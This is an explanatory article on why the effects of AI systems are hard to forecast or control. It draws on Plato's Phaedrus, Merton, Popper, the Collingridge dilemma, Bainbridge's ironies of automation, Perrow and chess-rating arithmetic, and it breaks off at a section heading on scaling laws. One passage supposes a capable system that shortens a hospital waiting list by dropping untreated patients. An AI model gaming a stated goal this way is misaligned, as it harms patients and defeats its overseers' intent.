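# Unforeseen effects of powerful AI systems and the limits of forecasting them

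## What an unforeseen effect is

An unforeseen effect of an AI system is a result that the people who built or released the system did not expect. These systems are mostly programs that learn from large collections of text, images or records, and then write, advise, diagnose or carry out tasks on a computer. Their makers test them before release, but some effects become known only afterwards, such as odd behaviour on tasks that nobody tried or a change in what users can do without the program. Some effects are downstream, meaning that they reach people or institutions through a chain of further steps. For example, a school changes its examinations because its pupils have changed how they write. Cases like these have led to the general claim that AI has more effects than its makers can forecast or control. The claim is hard to assess because "unforeseen" can mean several things and because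 forecasting and control are different abilities, difficulties that are both much older than computers.

In Plato's *Phaedrus* (Fowler's 1914 translation), Socrates tells a story about the invention of writing. The god Theuth presents it to Thamus, the king of Egypt, and promises that it will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus answers that it will make them forgetful, because people who learn to write "will not practice their memory" and will rely on marks outside themselves. They will read many things without instruction and seem to know what they do not know. Thamus says that the person who invents an art is not the one able to judge whether it helps or harms its users, and that Theuth's fatherly affection for letters has misled him.

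Thamus foresees the effect and names its mechanism, disuse. Only the inventor has missed it. The story offers no evidence for the effect, since nobody in it tests people's memory before and after they learn to write. Phaedrus notices this at once and remarks that Socrates easily makes up stories of Egypt.

The Greek word for what Theuth offers is *pharmakon*. Fowler translates it as "elixir", and Jowett's version of *Phaedrus* has "specific", an old term for a remedy against a particular complaint. *Phaedrus Part IV Pharmakon and Logos* (2014), a commentary on the dialogue, suggests "drug" as the closest English word, since a drug can also be a medicine or a poison. The philosopher Jacques Derrida based a 1968 essay on this double meaning, and Alexander and Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI writing debate is eerily similar to the one that rocked ancient Greece*, apply it to AI. They argue that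 a text generator helps people with knowledge and judgment find, organise and test ideas, but lets people who use it as a substitute for knowledge and judgment produce fluent prose without understanding. Their article is a commentary and presents no data. Their claim is milder than Thamus's because they attribute the harm to how people use the tool, while he expects harm even from ordinary use of the kind the inventor intended.

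In medicine, harm caused by a treatment or by the person who gives it is called iatrogenic, from the Greek *iatros*, physician. *Iatrogenesis in the Context of Residential Dementia Care* compares dictionary definitions of the term. Merriam-Webster's requires that the doctor or treatment induce the illness inadvertently, while Taber's medical dictionary includes any injury or illness that occurs because of medical care. The wider definition is more useful because doctors often know the risk and accept it. Iatrogenic harm can also occur without a mistake. *Iatrogenic risks and maternal health* includes the adverse effects of the treatment itself, along with surgical slips and wrong prescriptions.

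In *Diseases Due to Medical Treatment*, the physician Perry (1961) traced the suspicion that treatment can cause disease back to Molière, and said that complications of drug therapy had increased greatly over the same thirty years in which many powerful new drugs were introduced. The World Health Organization (WHO) reports in *Patient safety* (2023) that health care harms around one in ten patients and that more than half of this harm is preventable, while known precautions do not prevent the rest.

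Critics of AI sometimes borrow a phrase from medicine and say that a remedy "cures while diminishing the patient". This means that the measure the remedy targets improves while a capacity outside that measure declines. Suppose an AI aid raises the number of correct diagnoses in a clinic, but the doctors who use it become worse at diagnosing unaided, an effect researchers have looked for in colonoscopy. A clinic that counts only diagnoses made with the aid will record only the improvement. Such a loss is usually called deskilling, in which people lose an ability after a tool starts doing the task for them. Whether the loss matters depends on how often people must manage without the tool, and on whether they need the old ability to notice when the tool is wrong.

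### Unintended is not the same as unforeseen

An unintended effect is a result that was not the action's purpose, whether or not anyone expected it. An unforeseen effect is one that the people who acted did not expect, though others may have. In ordinary speech, and in some scholarship, people use the two terms interchangeably. For example, the entry on the subject in Econlib, an online economics library, describes a law that human actions always have effects that are "unanticipated or unintended", as if the two words meant the same thing.

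The sociologist Robert K. Merton, whose 1936 paper on why anticipation fails founded the modern literature, wrote about *unanticipated* consequences. Later writers came to prefer the word "unintended" but still used it to mean "unanticipated". In 2015, the social scientist Frank de Zwart objected that merging the two terms hides a common kind of case, in which nobody wanted an effect but the people in charge expected it. For example, a doctor who prescribes a drug with known side effects doesn't intend them, but she has weighed them. When a government or a company does the same and the expected harm occurs, calling it an "unintended consequence" makes the result of a decision look like an accident.

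De Zwart used a two-by-two table to sort effects by whether they were intended and whether they were anticipated. He left the cell for intended but unanticipated effects empty because he thought that nobody can intend a result without anticipating it. Singh and Kotasthane (2017), in *Differentiating Unintended Consequences from Unanticipated Ones*, accept his distinction but fill the empty cell. They argue that effects have a size as well as a kind, and that a planned benefit can turn out larger than anticipated. Penicillin and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, once the standard gases in refrigerators and spray cans) together provide an example for each cell.

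| | Foreseen by those who acted | Not foreseen by those who acted |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended** | CFCs cool food without the fire and poison risks of earlier refrigerants | Concentrated penicillin works far better than its discoverer had imagined |
| **Unintended** | Bacteria become resistant to penicillin, as Fleming had warned | CFCs damage the ozone layer |

The same point about size applies to harms. Singh and Kotasthane give the example of a policy that adds to air pollution. A planner who expected emissions to rise by 0.5% and saw them rise by 75% foresaw the kind of effect but not its size. They therefore count the underestimated part of a known harm as unanticipated. This is useful for AI because a company may list "misuse" or "over-reliance" among a product's risks and still be quite wrong about how much of either there will be.

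Some unforeseen effects are good. Singh and Kotasthane give the example of withdrawing banknotes to curb tax evasion, which may also push people towards digital payment, a benefit the planners may not have had in mind. Other unforeseen effects are drawbacks that accompany a success. CFCs worked as refrigerants but damaged the ozone layer. Still others are the opposite of what was intended. Irrigation that a farmer installs to raise yields can leave salt in the soil that eventually lowers them. The encyclopedia article *Unintended Consequences* cites Ivan Illich, a critic of industrial society who argued in the 1970s that technology in general becomes counterproductive past a certain threshold, creating new problems even as it solves old ones.

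It matters which of these a critic is alleging. Theuth promised that writing would improve memory, and Thamus predicted that it would weaken memory, so Thamus's charge is that writing defeats its own purpose. The diagnostic aid improved diagnoses, as its makers said it would, so the doctors' loss of skill is a drawback, possibly a serious one, rather than a failure of the aid's purpose. Pointing out that diagnoses improved does not answer a critic who objects to the loss of skill.

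### Forecasting and control

The claim that AI has more effects than its makers can forecast or control combines two claims. The forecasting claim is that makers cannot tell, when they release a system, which important effects will follow. The control claim is that once an effect is visible, neither the makers nor anyone else can stop or reverse it without unacceptable expense or harm. Either claim can be true while the other is false, as the two historical cases in the table show fairly well.

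Alexander Fleming forecast antibiotic resistance unusually well. He discovered penicillin in 1928 and shared a Nobel Prize for it in 1945, and his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (1945), ends with a warning. He said that an overdose was hardly a danger, because the drug is practically non-poisonous, but that an underdose might be. Laboratory workers could easily make microbes resistant by exposing them to too little penicillin to kill them, he said, and this had occasionally happened in patients. He imagined a Mr X who buys penicillin for a sore throat, takes too little, and passes the surviving, resistant streptococci to his wife, who develops pneumonia and dies because penicillin no longer works against them.

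Fleming's forecast drew on earlier work by others. *The Silent Pandemic*, a history of resistance, recounts that Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain identified a strain of bacteria with a penicillin-destroying enzyme in 1940, three years before the drug became available for medical use in the United States. Fleming correctly predicted the kind of effect and part of its mechanism. His lecture did not mention that bacteria can pass resistance to one another, which researchers in Japan identified in the 1950s, according to the review *Biogenic Nanosilver against Multidrug-Resistant Bacteria (MDRB)*. His advice to "use enough" was also incomplete, since a higher dose can favour even more resistant bacteria, as the science writer Zimmer (2016) points out.

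Doctors began to meet resistant strains within a few years of Fleming's warning, Zimmer writes, and scientists who repeated it were mostly ignored. Their colleagues did not dispute the biology, but they expected drug companies to keep producing new antibiotics, so that a doctor could always switch to another. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) reports in *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025) that one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections resisted antibiotic treatment in 2023, and that resistance to over 40% of the antibiotics that the WHO monitors increased between 2018 and 2023.

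People forecast antibiotic resistance but did not control it. That does not mean they could not have controlled it. The reported share of resistant infections is one in three in the WHO's South-East Asian and Eastern Mediterranean regions and one in seven in the Americas, and resistance is more common where health systems lack the means to diagnose and treat infections. Differences of that size suggest that what people do still affects resistance, although the figures are least reliable for countries with weak laboratories.

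Chemists introduced CFCs around 1930 as nonflammable, nontoxic refrigerants, and by those standards the compounds were excellent. The chemists had no reason to think about the upper atmosphere. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that ultraviolet light would break CFCs apart there and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The loss was much larger than the models of the day had predicted, so it surprised even the people who had been warning about it. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later tightened the limits into a phase-out. The geophysicist Henry Pollack, whom *Unintended Consequences* cites, calls the ozone hole an "inadvertent experiment", one whose result society learned by living through it.

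Forecasting failed for CFCs, but control largely worked, though it came late and the damage is slow to repair because the compounds stay in the air for decades. A likely reason control worked better for CFCs than for penicillin is that fewer parties were involved. A fairly small number of firms made CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. Millions of doctors and patients used penicillin, each with a good private reason, and the bacteria kept evolving whatever anyone agreed.

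The two cases also show that whether an effect is foreseen depends on the person and the date. Chemists in 1930 did not foresee ozone loss. A manufacturer who kept producing CFCs after 1974 had at least heard the forecast, so the same effect belongs in a different cell of the table for him. Fleming foresaw resistance, but his Mr X, who takes the penicillin, does not. When someone calls an effect of AI unforeseen, one has to ask whether nobody foresaw it or whether only the people who acted failed to.

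The right response depends on which of the two claims is true. If makers cannot forecast the effects of their systems but can correct them, monitoring the systems closely and fixing problems quickly may be enough. If they can forecast the effects but not correct them, monitoring after release is of little use, and the forecast helps only those willing to hold the system back.

### What a study needs

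A study that calls an effect unforeseen needs a record of what people expected before the effect appeared, and later recollections are a poor substitute. Imperial College London published the memories of Bill Frankland, an allergy specialist who had worked with Fleming. At the age of 106, Frankland recalled hearing Fleming predict in a 1936 lecture that doctors would overuse penicillin and that bacteria would become resistant. If he was right, the forecast came nine years before Fleming's Nobel lecture. But Frankland was speaking some eighty years after the event, and the lecture he remembered came four years before the first published results with purified penicillin. He also remembered a warning against overuse, which is the modern worry, whereas the 1945 Nobel lecture warns against taking too little. His memory may be accurate, but nobody can check it. AI Impacts' *Alexander Fleming antibiotic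 resistance and relevant lessons for the mitigation of risk* (2023), which treats Fleming as a precedent for work on AI risk, found it difficult to say how many years ahead of the problem he was, even with a firm date for the warning, because resistance emerged gradually over decades.

The study also needs a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the system or action. Abraham and Chain provided one by keeping two penicillin solutions of the same concentration at 37 degrees for three hours, one with an extract from the bacteria and one without. The solution with the extract lost all its power to stop bacteria growing, while the other kept its full strength, so the extract must have made the difference. A counterfactual is much harder to establish outside the laboratory. Some bacteria carried genes for resistance before anyone took penicillin, so the harm attributable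 to the drug is only the resistance beyond what would have existed anyway.

Someone also has to measure the effect in the same way over time. According to PAHO, the WHO's surveillance of antimicrobial resistance covered 25 countries in 2016 and 104 in 2023, and 48% of countries still reported no data in 2023. A change in a worldwide average can therefore reflect a change in which countries report. The problem is often worse with AI, because nobody thought to record a baseline for the capacity that may be declining.

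Researchers have a few standard ways to estimate the counterfactual. A randomised trial assigns people to conditions by chance, so that researchers can attribute differences in outcome to the condition. An observational study compares groups or periods as they occur, so the groups may have differed in some other way from the start. Experiments on the AI systems themselves often use fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour, so that researchers can compare the altered model with the original. None of these designs provides a record of what people expected beforehand. A flawless trial can establish that an AI aid weakened its users' skill without showing whether the company that sold the aid had expected this.

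## Arguments that effects cannot be fully foreseen

A company that fails to foresee an effect of its product may have been careless, or it may have had no way of knowing. Since the 1930s, sociologists, philosophers, computer scientists and researchers of industrial accidents have argued that people cannot foresee some effects of their actions. Most of these arguments are older than the AI systems to which people now apply them. They all rest on general features of people, knowledge and machines, not on measurements of those systems, so testing them means checking whether their premises are true and how widely their conclusions apply.

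### Merton's five causes

In his 1936 paper, Merton asked why people who act with a purpose so often fail to anticipate the results. The simplest of his five causes is ignorance. People act before they know enough, sometimes because nobody has the facts and sometimes because finding them would take time they need for other things. *Is Technology our Enemy?*, a Bocconi University essay on the history of technology, describes a form of this ignorance among inventors, who often make things that work before anyone understands why. From 1912, the Haber-Bosch process made ammonia for fertiliser from nitrogen in the air. It came to feed much of the world, but nobody suspected until much later that the nitrates would cause algal blooms and dead zones in coastal waters. The essay also describes AI as an invention that works before anyone understands why, and contrasts it with climate change. Experts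 do not know how bad climate change will be, but they can estimate the probabilities of a range of outcomes, whereas they have no established science for doing this with AI.

Merton's next cause is error, most often the assumption that what worked before will work again. He then described the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which people want the immediate result so much that they do not consider any other. Basic values can have the same effect, because someone who thinks an action is a duty may not ask what will follow from it. Merton took his example from Max Weber's account of Protestantism, in which believers worked hard and spent little because their faith required it, and the wealth they accumulated eventually weakened their austerity. The last cause is that a public prediction can change people's behaviour. Marx predicted that workers would grow steadily poorer, socialists spread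 the prediction, and workers who heard it joined unions that slowed the process.

Merton's list implies that people who act will sometimes be surprised, because everyone who acts is exposed to at least some of these causes and each can hide an effect. This argument is valid, but it doesn't establish how often surprises happen. Ignorance can prevent anyone from foreseeing an effect, while interest and values only stop the people who act from looking. An outsider with no stake may therefore see what they miss, as Thamus did with writing. Much of the list thus explains why the people who act fail to foresee an effect, but leaves open whether somebody else could have foreseen it.

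Sociologists have used Merton's list for about eighty years without improving it much. In *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, Mica (2015) found that some accepted it, some extended it or absorbed it into their own schemes, and others replaced it with another author's classification, mostly with little reference to one another's work.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

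Merton's point about public predictions fits into a small formula. Let *h* be the harm that occurs, say the number of patients a month whom a diagnostic program's mistakes injure. Let *a* be the harm that would occur if nobody published a forecast, *f* the forecast that an agency publishes, and *b* the strength of people's reaction, measured as the number of injuries they prevent for each injury forecast. Then

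*h* = *a* − *b*·*f*

Suppose that *a* is 60 and *b* is 0.5. The agency correctly calculates that 60 patients a month will be injured if it publishes nothing, and it publishes that number. Doctors believe the forecast and become more careful, which prevents 30 of the injuries, so the forecast is double the number that occur.

The agency can do better by choosing a forecast that will still be correct after people react to it, so that *h* equals *f*. Substituting *f* for *h* gives *f* = *a* − *b*·*f*, so *f* = *a*/(1 + *b*). With these numbers, the self-consistent forecast is 60/1.5, or 40. If the agency publishes 40, doctors prevent 20 injuries and 40 occur.

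| Strength of reaction (*b*) | Harm after the agency publishes 60 | Self-consistent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody reacts) | 60 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 45 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 40 |
| 1 | 0 | 30 |
| −0.5 (the reaction adds harm) | 90 | 120 |

However, the agency has to know *b*. If it publishes 40 because it believes *b* is 0.5, but *b* is actually 1, only 20 injuries occur. If the reaction to the forecast is weak enough, the agency can find the right forecast by trial and error. For example, if *b* is 0.5 and the agency starts at 60, then publishes each month's result as the next month's forecast, its forecasts will be 60, 30, 45, 37.5 and 41.25, approaching 40, provided nothing else changes. If *b* is 1, the forecasts will alternate between 60 and 0 indefinitely.

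In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast can stay correct after people react to it whenever their reaction changes smoothly with the forecast and the quantity stays within fixed bounds. A sudden jump in the reaction can rule out such a forecast. For example, if a regulator withdraws the program when the agency forecasts more than 50 injuries and otherwise does nothing, any forecast above 50 leads to no injuries and any forecast of 50 or less leads to 60, so no single number can come true. Even then, the agency can publish a conditional forecast of 60 injuries if the program stays in use and none if the regulator withdraws it, which is correct whatever the regulator does.

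The table's last row covers forecasts that help to bring about what they predict. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, includes a fictional example in which employers use a free program to estimate whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within a year. People who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some of them steal. The police use the same program to choose whom to investigate, and the resulting arrests raise its risk ratings for the same people. Because the example is fictional, it shows only that such a loop is possible. A forecaster who saw the arrests match the ratings would have no reason to suspect an error, so this kind of error is harder to notice than a forecast that fails.

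### Popper on the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that he could prove the future of society unpredictable. His target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was the belief that social science can discover laws of history and use them to foretell what must happen, as he took Marxists to believe. The core of his argument is short:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
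2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how human knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper's argument depends on the claim that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable, since almost nobody disputes that knowledge influences history. He reasoned that people cannot know today what they will discover only tomorrow, because if they did, they would already have discovered it. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay on his preface, gives the example that anyone who had a clear idea in 1957 of how the internet would work would have made the discovery then. Popper admitted that this reasoning was not a logical proof, but said he had proved in separate work, published in 1982, that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.

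Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's claim is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but do not know now, then nobody has it now, but that does not establish how much of it there will be. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they cannot know the answers to the questions whose answers they do not know. The professor is right, but he has not shown that the exam contains any such questions. The article also notes that some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build one. It grants that the course of history will probably depend on discoveries nobody expects, but it bases this on past evidence rather than logic. This concession gives people worried about AI most of what they need from Popper, though as a strong expectation rather than a proof.

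Even if Popper's argument is sound, it rules out less than its conclusion suggests. The philosopher McDonough holds that it refutes only certain forms of historicism. Popper himself wrote that it rules out prediction only so far as the growth of knowledge affects the outcome, and that economists, for example, can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he distinguished the predictions of science, which are conditional (water will boil if someone heats it enough), from prophecies, which announce an event without any condition. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, but Popper thought modern society was neither.

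Popper's argument applies to only some of the effects that people fear from AI. It hardly applies to the prediction that pupils who stop writing essays will write worse, because this is a conditional prediction about practice and skill, and people can make it without knowing any future discovery. It does apply to the prediction that half of all translators will have left the profession in fifteen years, which depends on what engineers invent in the meantime, what those inventions cost, and new uses for translators that nobody has yet thought of.

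### The Collingridge dilemma

Popper influenced David Collingridge, whose book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) linked the problem of forecasting to the problem of control. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes the best-known part, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people see the need, Collingridge continued, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. He gave the example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could anticipate smog, lead in petrol or the effect on how people live. These effects are now obvious, and changing them is a huge undertaking.

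Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, sets out the argument as a formal dilemma. Anyone who wants to control a technology must either predict its consequences early or react to them as they unfold. In this argument, control fails either way. Early predictions are unreliable, and by the time people react, the technology has become rigid because other technologies depend on it and would have to change too.

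Early predictions of downstream effects are unreliable because these effects depend on several things happening in turn. For example, schoolchildren might use a text generator for homework, practise writing less as a result, and become worse at writing unaided. Schools might respond by moving assessment into the examination hall, where pupils who work badly under time pressure would fall behind. If a forecaster has an independent 80% chance of being right about each of these five steps, the chance of being right about all of them is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. To have an even chance of being right about all five, the forecaster would need about an 87% chance on each.

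The 33% figure is calculated as if mistakes on different links were independent. If a forecaster who is right about one link is always right about the others, the chance of getting the whole chain right is 80%. If a forecaster never makes more than one mistake, the chance is zero, because the five 20% chances of a mistake add up to 100%, so every forecast contains one. Real forecasters presumably fall somewhere between. Even 33% is much better than guessing, since if each link had three equally likely outcomes, a random guess would have a 1 in 243 chance of getting all five right. A forecaster who can revise the forecast after each step only needs to predict the next link, and the chance of getting that right is still 80%.

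An effect can be likely even if each chain of events that could cause it is unlikely, because there may be several such chains. Suppose three independent chains of five steps could each leave the same pupils behind, and each step has a probability of 0.8. The probability that at least one chain runs to the end is then about 70%. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident about the effect with little idea of which chain will produce it.

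Croy objects that Collingridge allows for only two states, near-total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, when most technologies are somewhere in between. The car's effects may have been unpredictable in 1908, but someone introducing an electric car in 1990 could forecast its effects far better, because people had lived with cars for decades. The dilemma is strict only where a technology becomes entrenched before its harms become visible, which has to be judged case by case. CFCs were thoroughly entrenched by 1974, yet governments still phased them out.

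*Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews forty years of regulation and finds that industrial democracies have controlled environmental and safety risks better than the dilemma suggests. Most of the successes involved a new technology that did harm in a familiar way. Regulators can predict a new engine's pollution without understanding the engine, because it still burns fuel and emits gases whose chemistry is well understood. Control usually came late, after millions of dirty cars were already on the road, and the article notes that this counts as success only where the environment can recover from the delay. It also lists kinds of risk that people have managed badly, including those that depend heavily on how people and institutions respond to an innovation and those that come from broad, poorly defined capabilities. A text generator that anyone can use for almost anything seems to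 pose both kinds, so the good record with exhaust gases is weak grounds for optimism about it.

People with a stake in the outcome also tend to settle uncertainty in their own favour. The same article describes work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how many fish can safely be caught. They argued that people who profit from fishing press for the optimistic estimate, which leads to overfishing even where laws exist to prevent it. Collingridge wrote as if early ignorance were only a lack of evidence, and he advised favouring decisions that are easy to reverse. If Ludwig and his colleagues are right, those with most to gain will use that ignorance to promote whatever estimate suits them.

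### Automation, workarounds and accidents

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, argued that automation leaves operators less able to cope with the hardest situations, which they still have to handle. Designers regard operators as slow and unreliable, so they automate every task they know how to automate. The operator is left with the tasks they could not work out, above all taking over when something unexpected happens. But an operator who only watches a machine gets little practice, so her skill declines. She also lacks the up-to-date understanding of the process that she would have built up by controlling it.

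Bainbridge added that even a motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She also noticed that a plant's owners could be misled because the loss of skill is delayed. The first people to supervise an automatic system had usually run the plant by hand, and the system relied on their skill without anyone accounting for it. Their successors would never have acquired that skill. One of the ironies she described is that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

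Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" forecasts that people will lose skills they no longer practise, although it is sometimes cited as evidence that automation has effects nobody can foresee. The paper reports no new experiment and gives no rate of decline, but it describes the same mechanism as Thamus did and adds the conditions under which the loss would matter. A company that sells a diagnostic aid today may not know how much skill its users will lose, but it can hardly claim that nobody warned of the loss.

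David Woods and Sidney Dekker, who study human error and safety, described how such effects remain hidden from designers and managers. Allspaw (2026), in *Common reverberations of introducing AI*, retells the sequence from their paper in six steps:

1. A new technology gives people new capabilities.
2. The capabilities raise what others demand and expect, so people use the technology, and it brings new complexities with it.
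3. The people who do the work adapt and invent workarounds to cope with the complexities and meet the higher expectations.
4. The complexities and workarounds come as a surprise to the designers, who made no allowance for them.
5. Eventually a situation arises that nobody anticipated, and the workarounds, which are incomplete and brittle, do not cover it.
6. Because the workarounds had hidden the trouble, everything seemed from a distance to be running smoothly, and people looking back blame human error.

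Allspaw applies the steps to programmers who use AI to write code. They now review code they did not write, which is often harder than checking their own. Each develops private rules, such as confirming that every software package the program refers to exists. Managers get used to the faster output, the volume grows, and reviews become shallower. One day a malicious package gets through, and the managers say the programmer should have caught it.

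Allspaw says he constructed this case to see whether the pattern would fit. It does, but its six steps are so general that they would fit almost any accident that follows a new tool. A real test would record workarounds before an accident and compare workplaces that have many with workplaces that have few. The sequence is more useful for showing who knows what. When the package gets through, the managers are surprised, but the programmers are much less so, because they had private rules for the sort of trouble they expected. An effect can therefore be common knowledge among the people who use a tool even though neither the company that made the tool nor the company that bought it foresaw it.

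The sociologist Charles Perrow went further in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems however well people do their jobs. He classified systems by their complexity and coupling. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, events follow one another quickly, leaving little time to stop and think. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled, so neither is especially prone to such accidents. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, so small failures will sooner or later combine in a way that nobody has considered, and the effects will spread through the plant before anyone understands them. Safety devices do not remove the problem, because each one is another part that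 can interact with the rest.

Engineers who test every part of a system and every pair of parts will still have tested only a small share of the combinations that could fail. A system with 100 parts contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. The parts may also belong to different owners. *TASRA* gives the example of the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the value of American shares within minutes. People later reversed most of the damage. No company could have discovered the crash by testing only its own program.

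The safety record of the industries that seemed to fit Perrow's theory best is evidence against it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that fatal accidents in civil aviation have declined for decades, and that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to no projected deaths from radiation. The Chernobyl accident, which involved bad design, poor training and reckless operation, killed about 35 people soon afterwards, and researchers expect about 4,000 more to die early of cancer. By comparison, pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Perrow could reply that he called accidents inevitable, not frequent, but that defence makes his theory hard to refute, because any safe year is consistent with a later accident.

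The article attributes the good record to layers of redundancy and to a small number of facilities or standard designs, run by competent organisations that share what they learn. These organisations could stop most accidents early without foreseeing each one. The same conditions therefore bear on whether AI could match that record, and a program that millions of people use for unrelated tasks does not obviously meet them.

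### Predicting a better player

One argument applies specifically to very capable AI. In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that creating minds greater than the human mind would end useful foresight, and that science-fiction writers already felt a wall across the future when they tried to imagine it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy developed this idea into a proof by contradiction in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). If a person could accurately predict every decision of a system smarter than any person, she could make the same decisions herself and would be as smart as the system. This contradicts the premise that the system is smarter than she is, so nobody can predict all its decisions.

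A player who could predict the move the world's best chess program would make in any position could play those moves herself and be as good as the program. A weaker player therefore cannot predict all of them, but she can predict some, since certain moves are forced and others are obvious.

Anyone with a copy of a game-playing program can also predict its every move, without any talent for the game, by entering the position and running the copy under the same conditions. Yampolskiy's proof does not exclude this, because the prediction relies on the program's skill rather than the predictor's. The makers of an AI system can likewise run copies of it before release, so his argument limits what they can work out by reasoning alone, but not what they can learn by testing. However, tests cannot cover every user and situation the system will meet.

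The usual reply is that a person who cannot predict the moves can often predict the result. Under the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, a player rated *d* points above the opponent has an expected score per game of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91, and 800 gives about 0.99. A spectator who barely knows the rules can therefore look up the ratings and forecast the result with great confidence. Yampolskiy accepts this and claims only that nobody can consistently predict a smarter system's particular actions, even if they know its final goal.

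A spectator can predict that a strong chess program will win without being able to predict which pieces its opponent will lose. That is enough in chess, because the rules fix the goal and only the result matters. Unintended effects, however, are mostly outcomes that the stated goal leaves out. Suppose that a hospital gives a very capable system the task of shortening its waiting list. The manager can be confident that the list will get shorter, but her confidence in the system's ability does not help her predict whether it will treat more patients or remove patients from the list without treatment.

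### Predicted and ignored

Together, these arguments make it very hard to believe that anyone could list in advance all the important effects of a widely used AI system. They do not show that any particular effect is unforeseeable. An incomplete forecast can also be useful, as a weather forecast is when it gives the chance of rain but not the time of each shower.

Critics of this tradition add that many effects now described as unforeseen were predicted by someone, and that the people in charge went ahead regardless. Doctors had known for centuries that lead is a poison, although Bocconi University lists leaded petrol among the innovations whose harm people discovered only later. In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that poisoning from leaded petrol would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government recognised the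 danger. This was an early description of Collingridge's dilemma, and Collingridge later used leaded petrol as an example of it. Daniel Ellsberg reached a similar conclusion from his study of how the United States became entangled in Vietnam. He found that advisers had told successive presidents in some detail what to expect, contrary to the popular account that leaders took one small step after another without seeing where they led.

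Hindsight makes this strong objection look stronger than it is. People remember Henderson because he was right, and have forgotten most of the mistaken warnings about other products. If critics name a hundred possible harms and five occur, all five were predicted, but the list would have been little help in deciding which harms to guard against. A warning shows that a decision-maker could have known better only if something distinguished it at the time from the warnings that turned out to be false, such as a known mechanism or the same person's record of dated and scored predictions. Henderson had the toxicology of lead, and Bainbridge had evidence from other work that unused skills decline. Someone who says only that AI will have terrible consequences gives a decision-maker nothing comparable to act on.

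## Extrapolation: what trends predict about a new model

The effects of an AI system depend on what it can do. Pupils, for example, can hand over their homework only to a program that writes a passable essay. A forecast of effects therefore starts with a forecast of ability, and a mistake about ability makes every later step unreliable. Developers can't test a new model until they have paid to train it, so they first train a series of smaller models, measure how performance changes with size, and extend the trend to the model they plan to build. Unlike most warnings about technology, these forecasts are numerical and can be checked within months, so researchers can say how accurate they are.

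### The scaling law for training loss

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that came next. It would be about 0.69 if the model gave every correct token a probability of one half, and about 1.39 if it gave each a probability of one quarter.

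Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted one formula to their final losses:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

- *L* is the loss at the end of training.
- *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- *D* is the number of tokens the model processes in training.
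- *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.
- *A* and α set the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- *B* and β do the same for the penalty for training on a limited amount of text.

If α were 0.3, a model with ten times as many parameters would have half the size penalty, and one with a thousand times as many would have an eighth. The curve is smooth, so a developer can estimate its shape from smaller models and use it to predict the loss of a larger one.

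The formula also helps developers divide a fixed amount of computation, or compute, between model size and training text. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so with compute fixed, a larger model has to train on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, would have done better with a quarter of the parameters and four times the text. They then trained such a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tasks.

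An earlier scaling law, published by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, had implied instead that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement largely to a training setting that Kaplan's team had kept the same for every model, and noted that most of that team's models were also much smaller than their own. By then, several companies had trained very large models on too little text. A trend that fits small experiments well can still mislead if those experiments differ from the large one in a way nobody has noticed.

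*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the corrected formula to smaller runs, used it to predict larger ones, and found that even this formula became less accurate as the gap in compute widened.

### Predictable loss, surprising abilities

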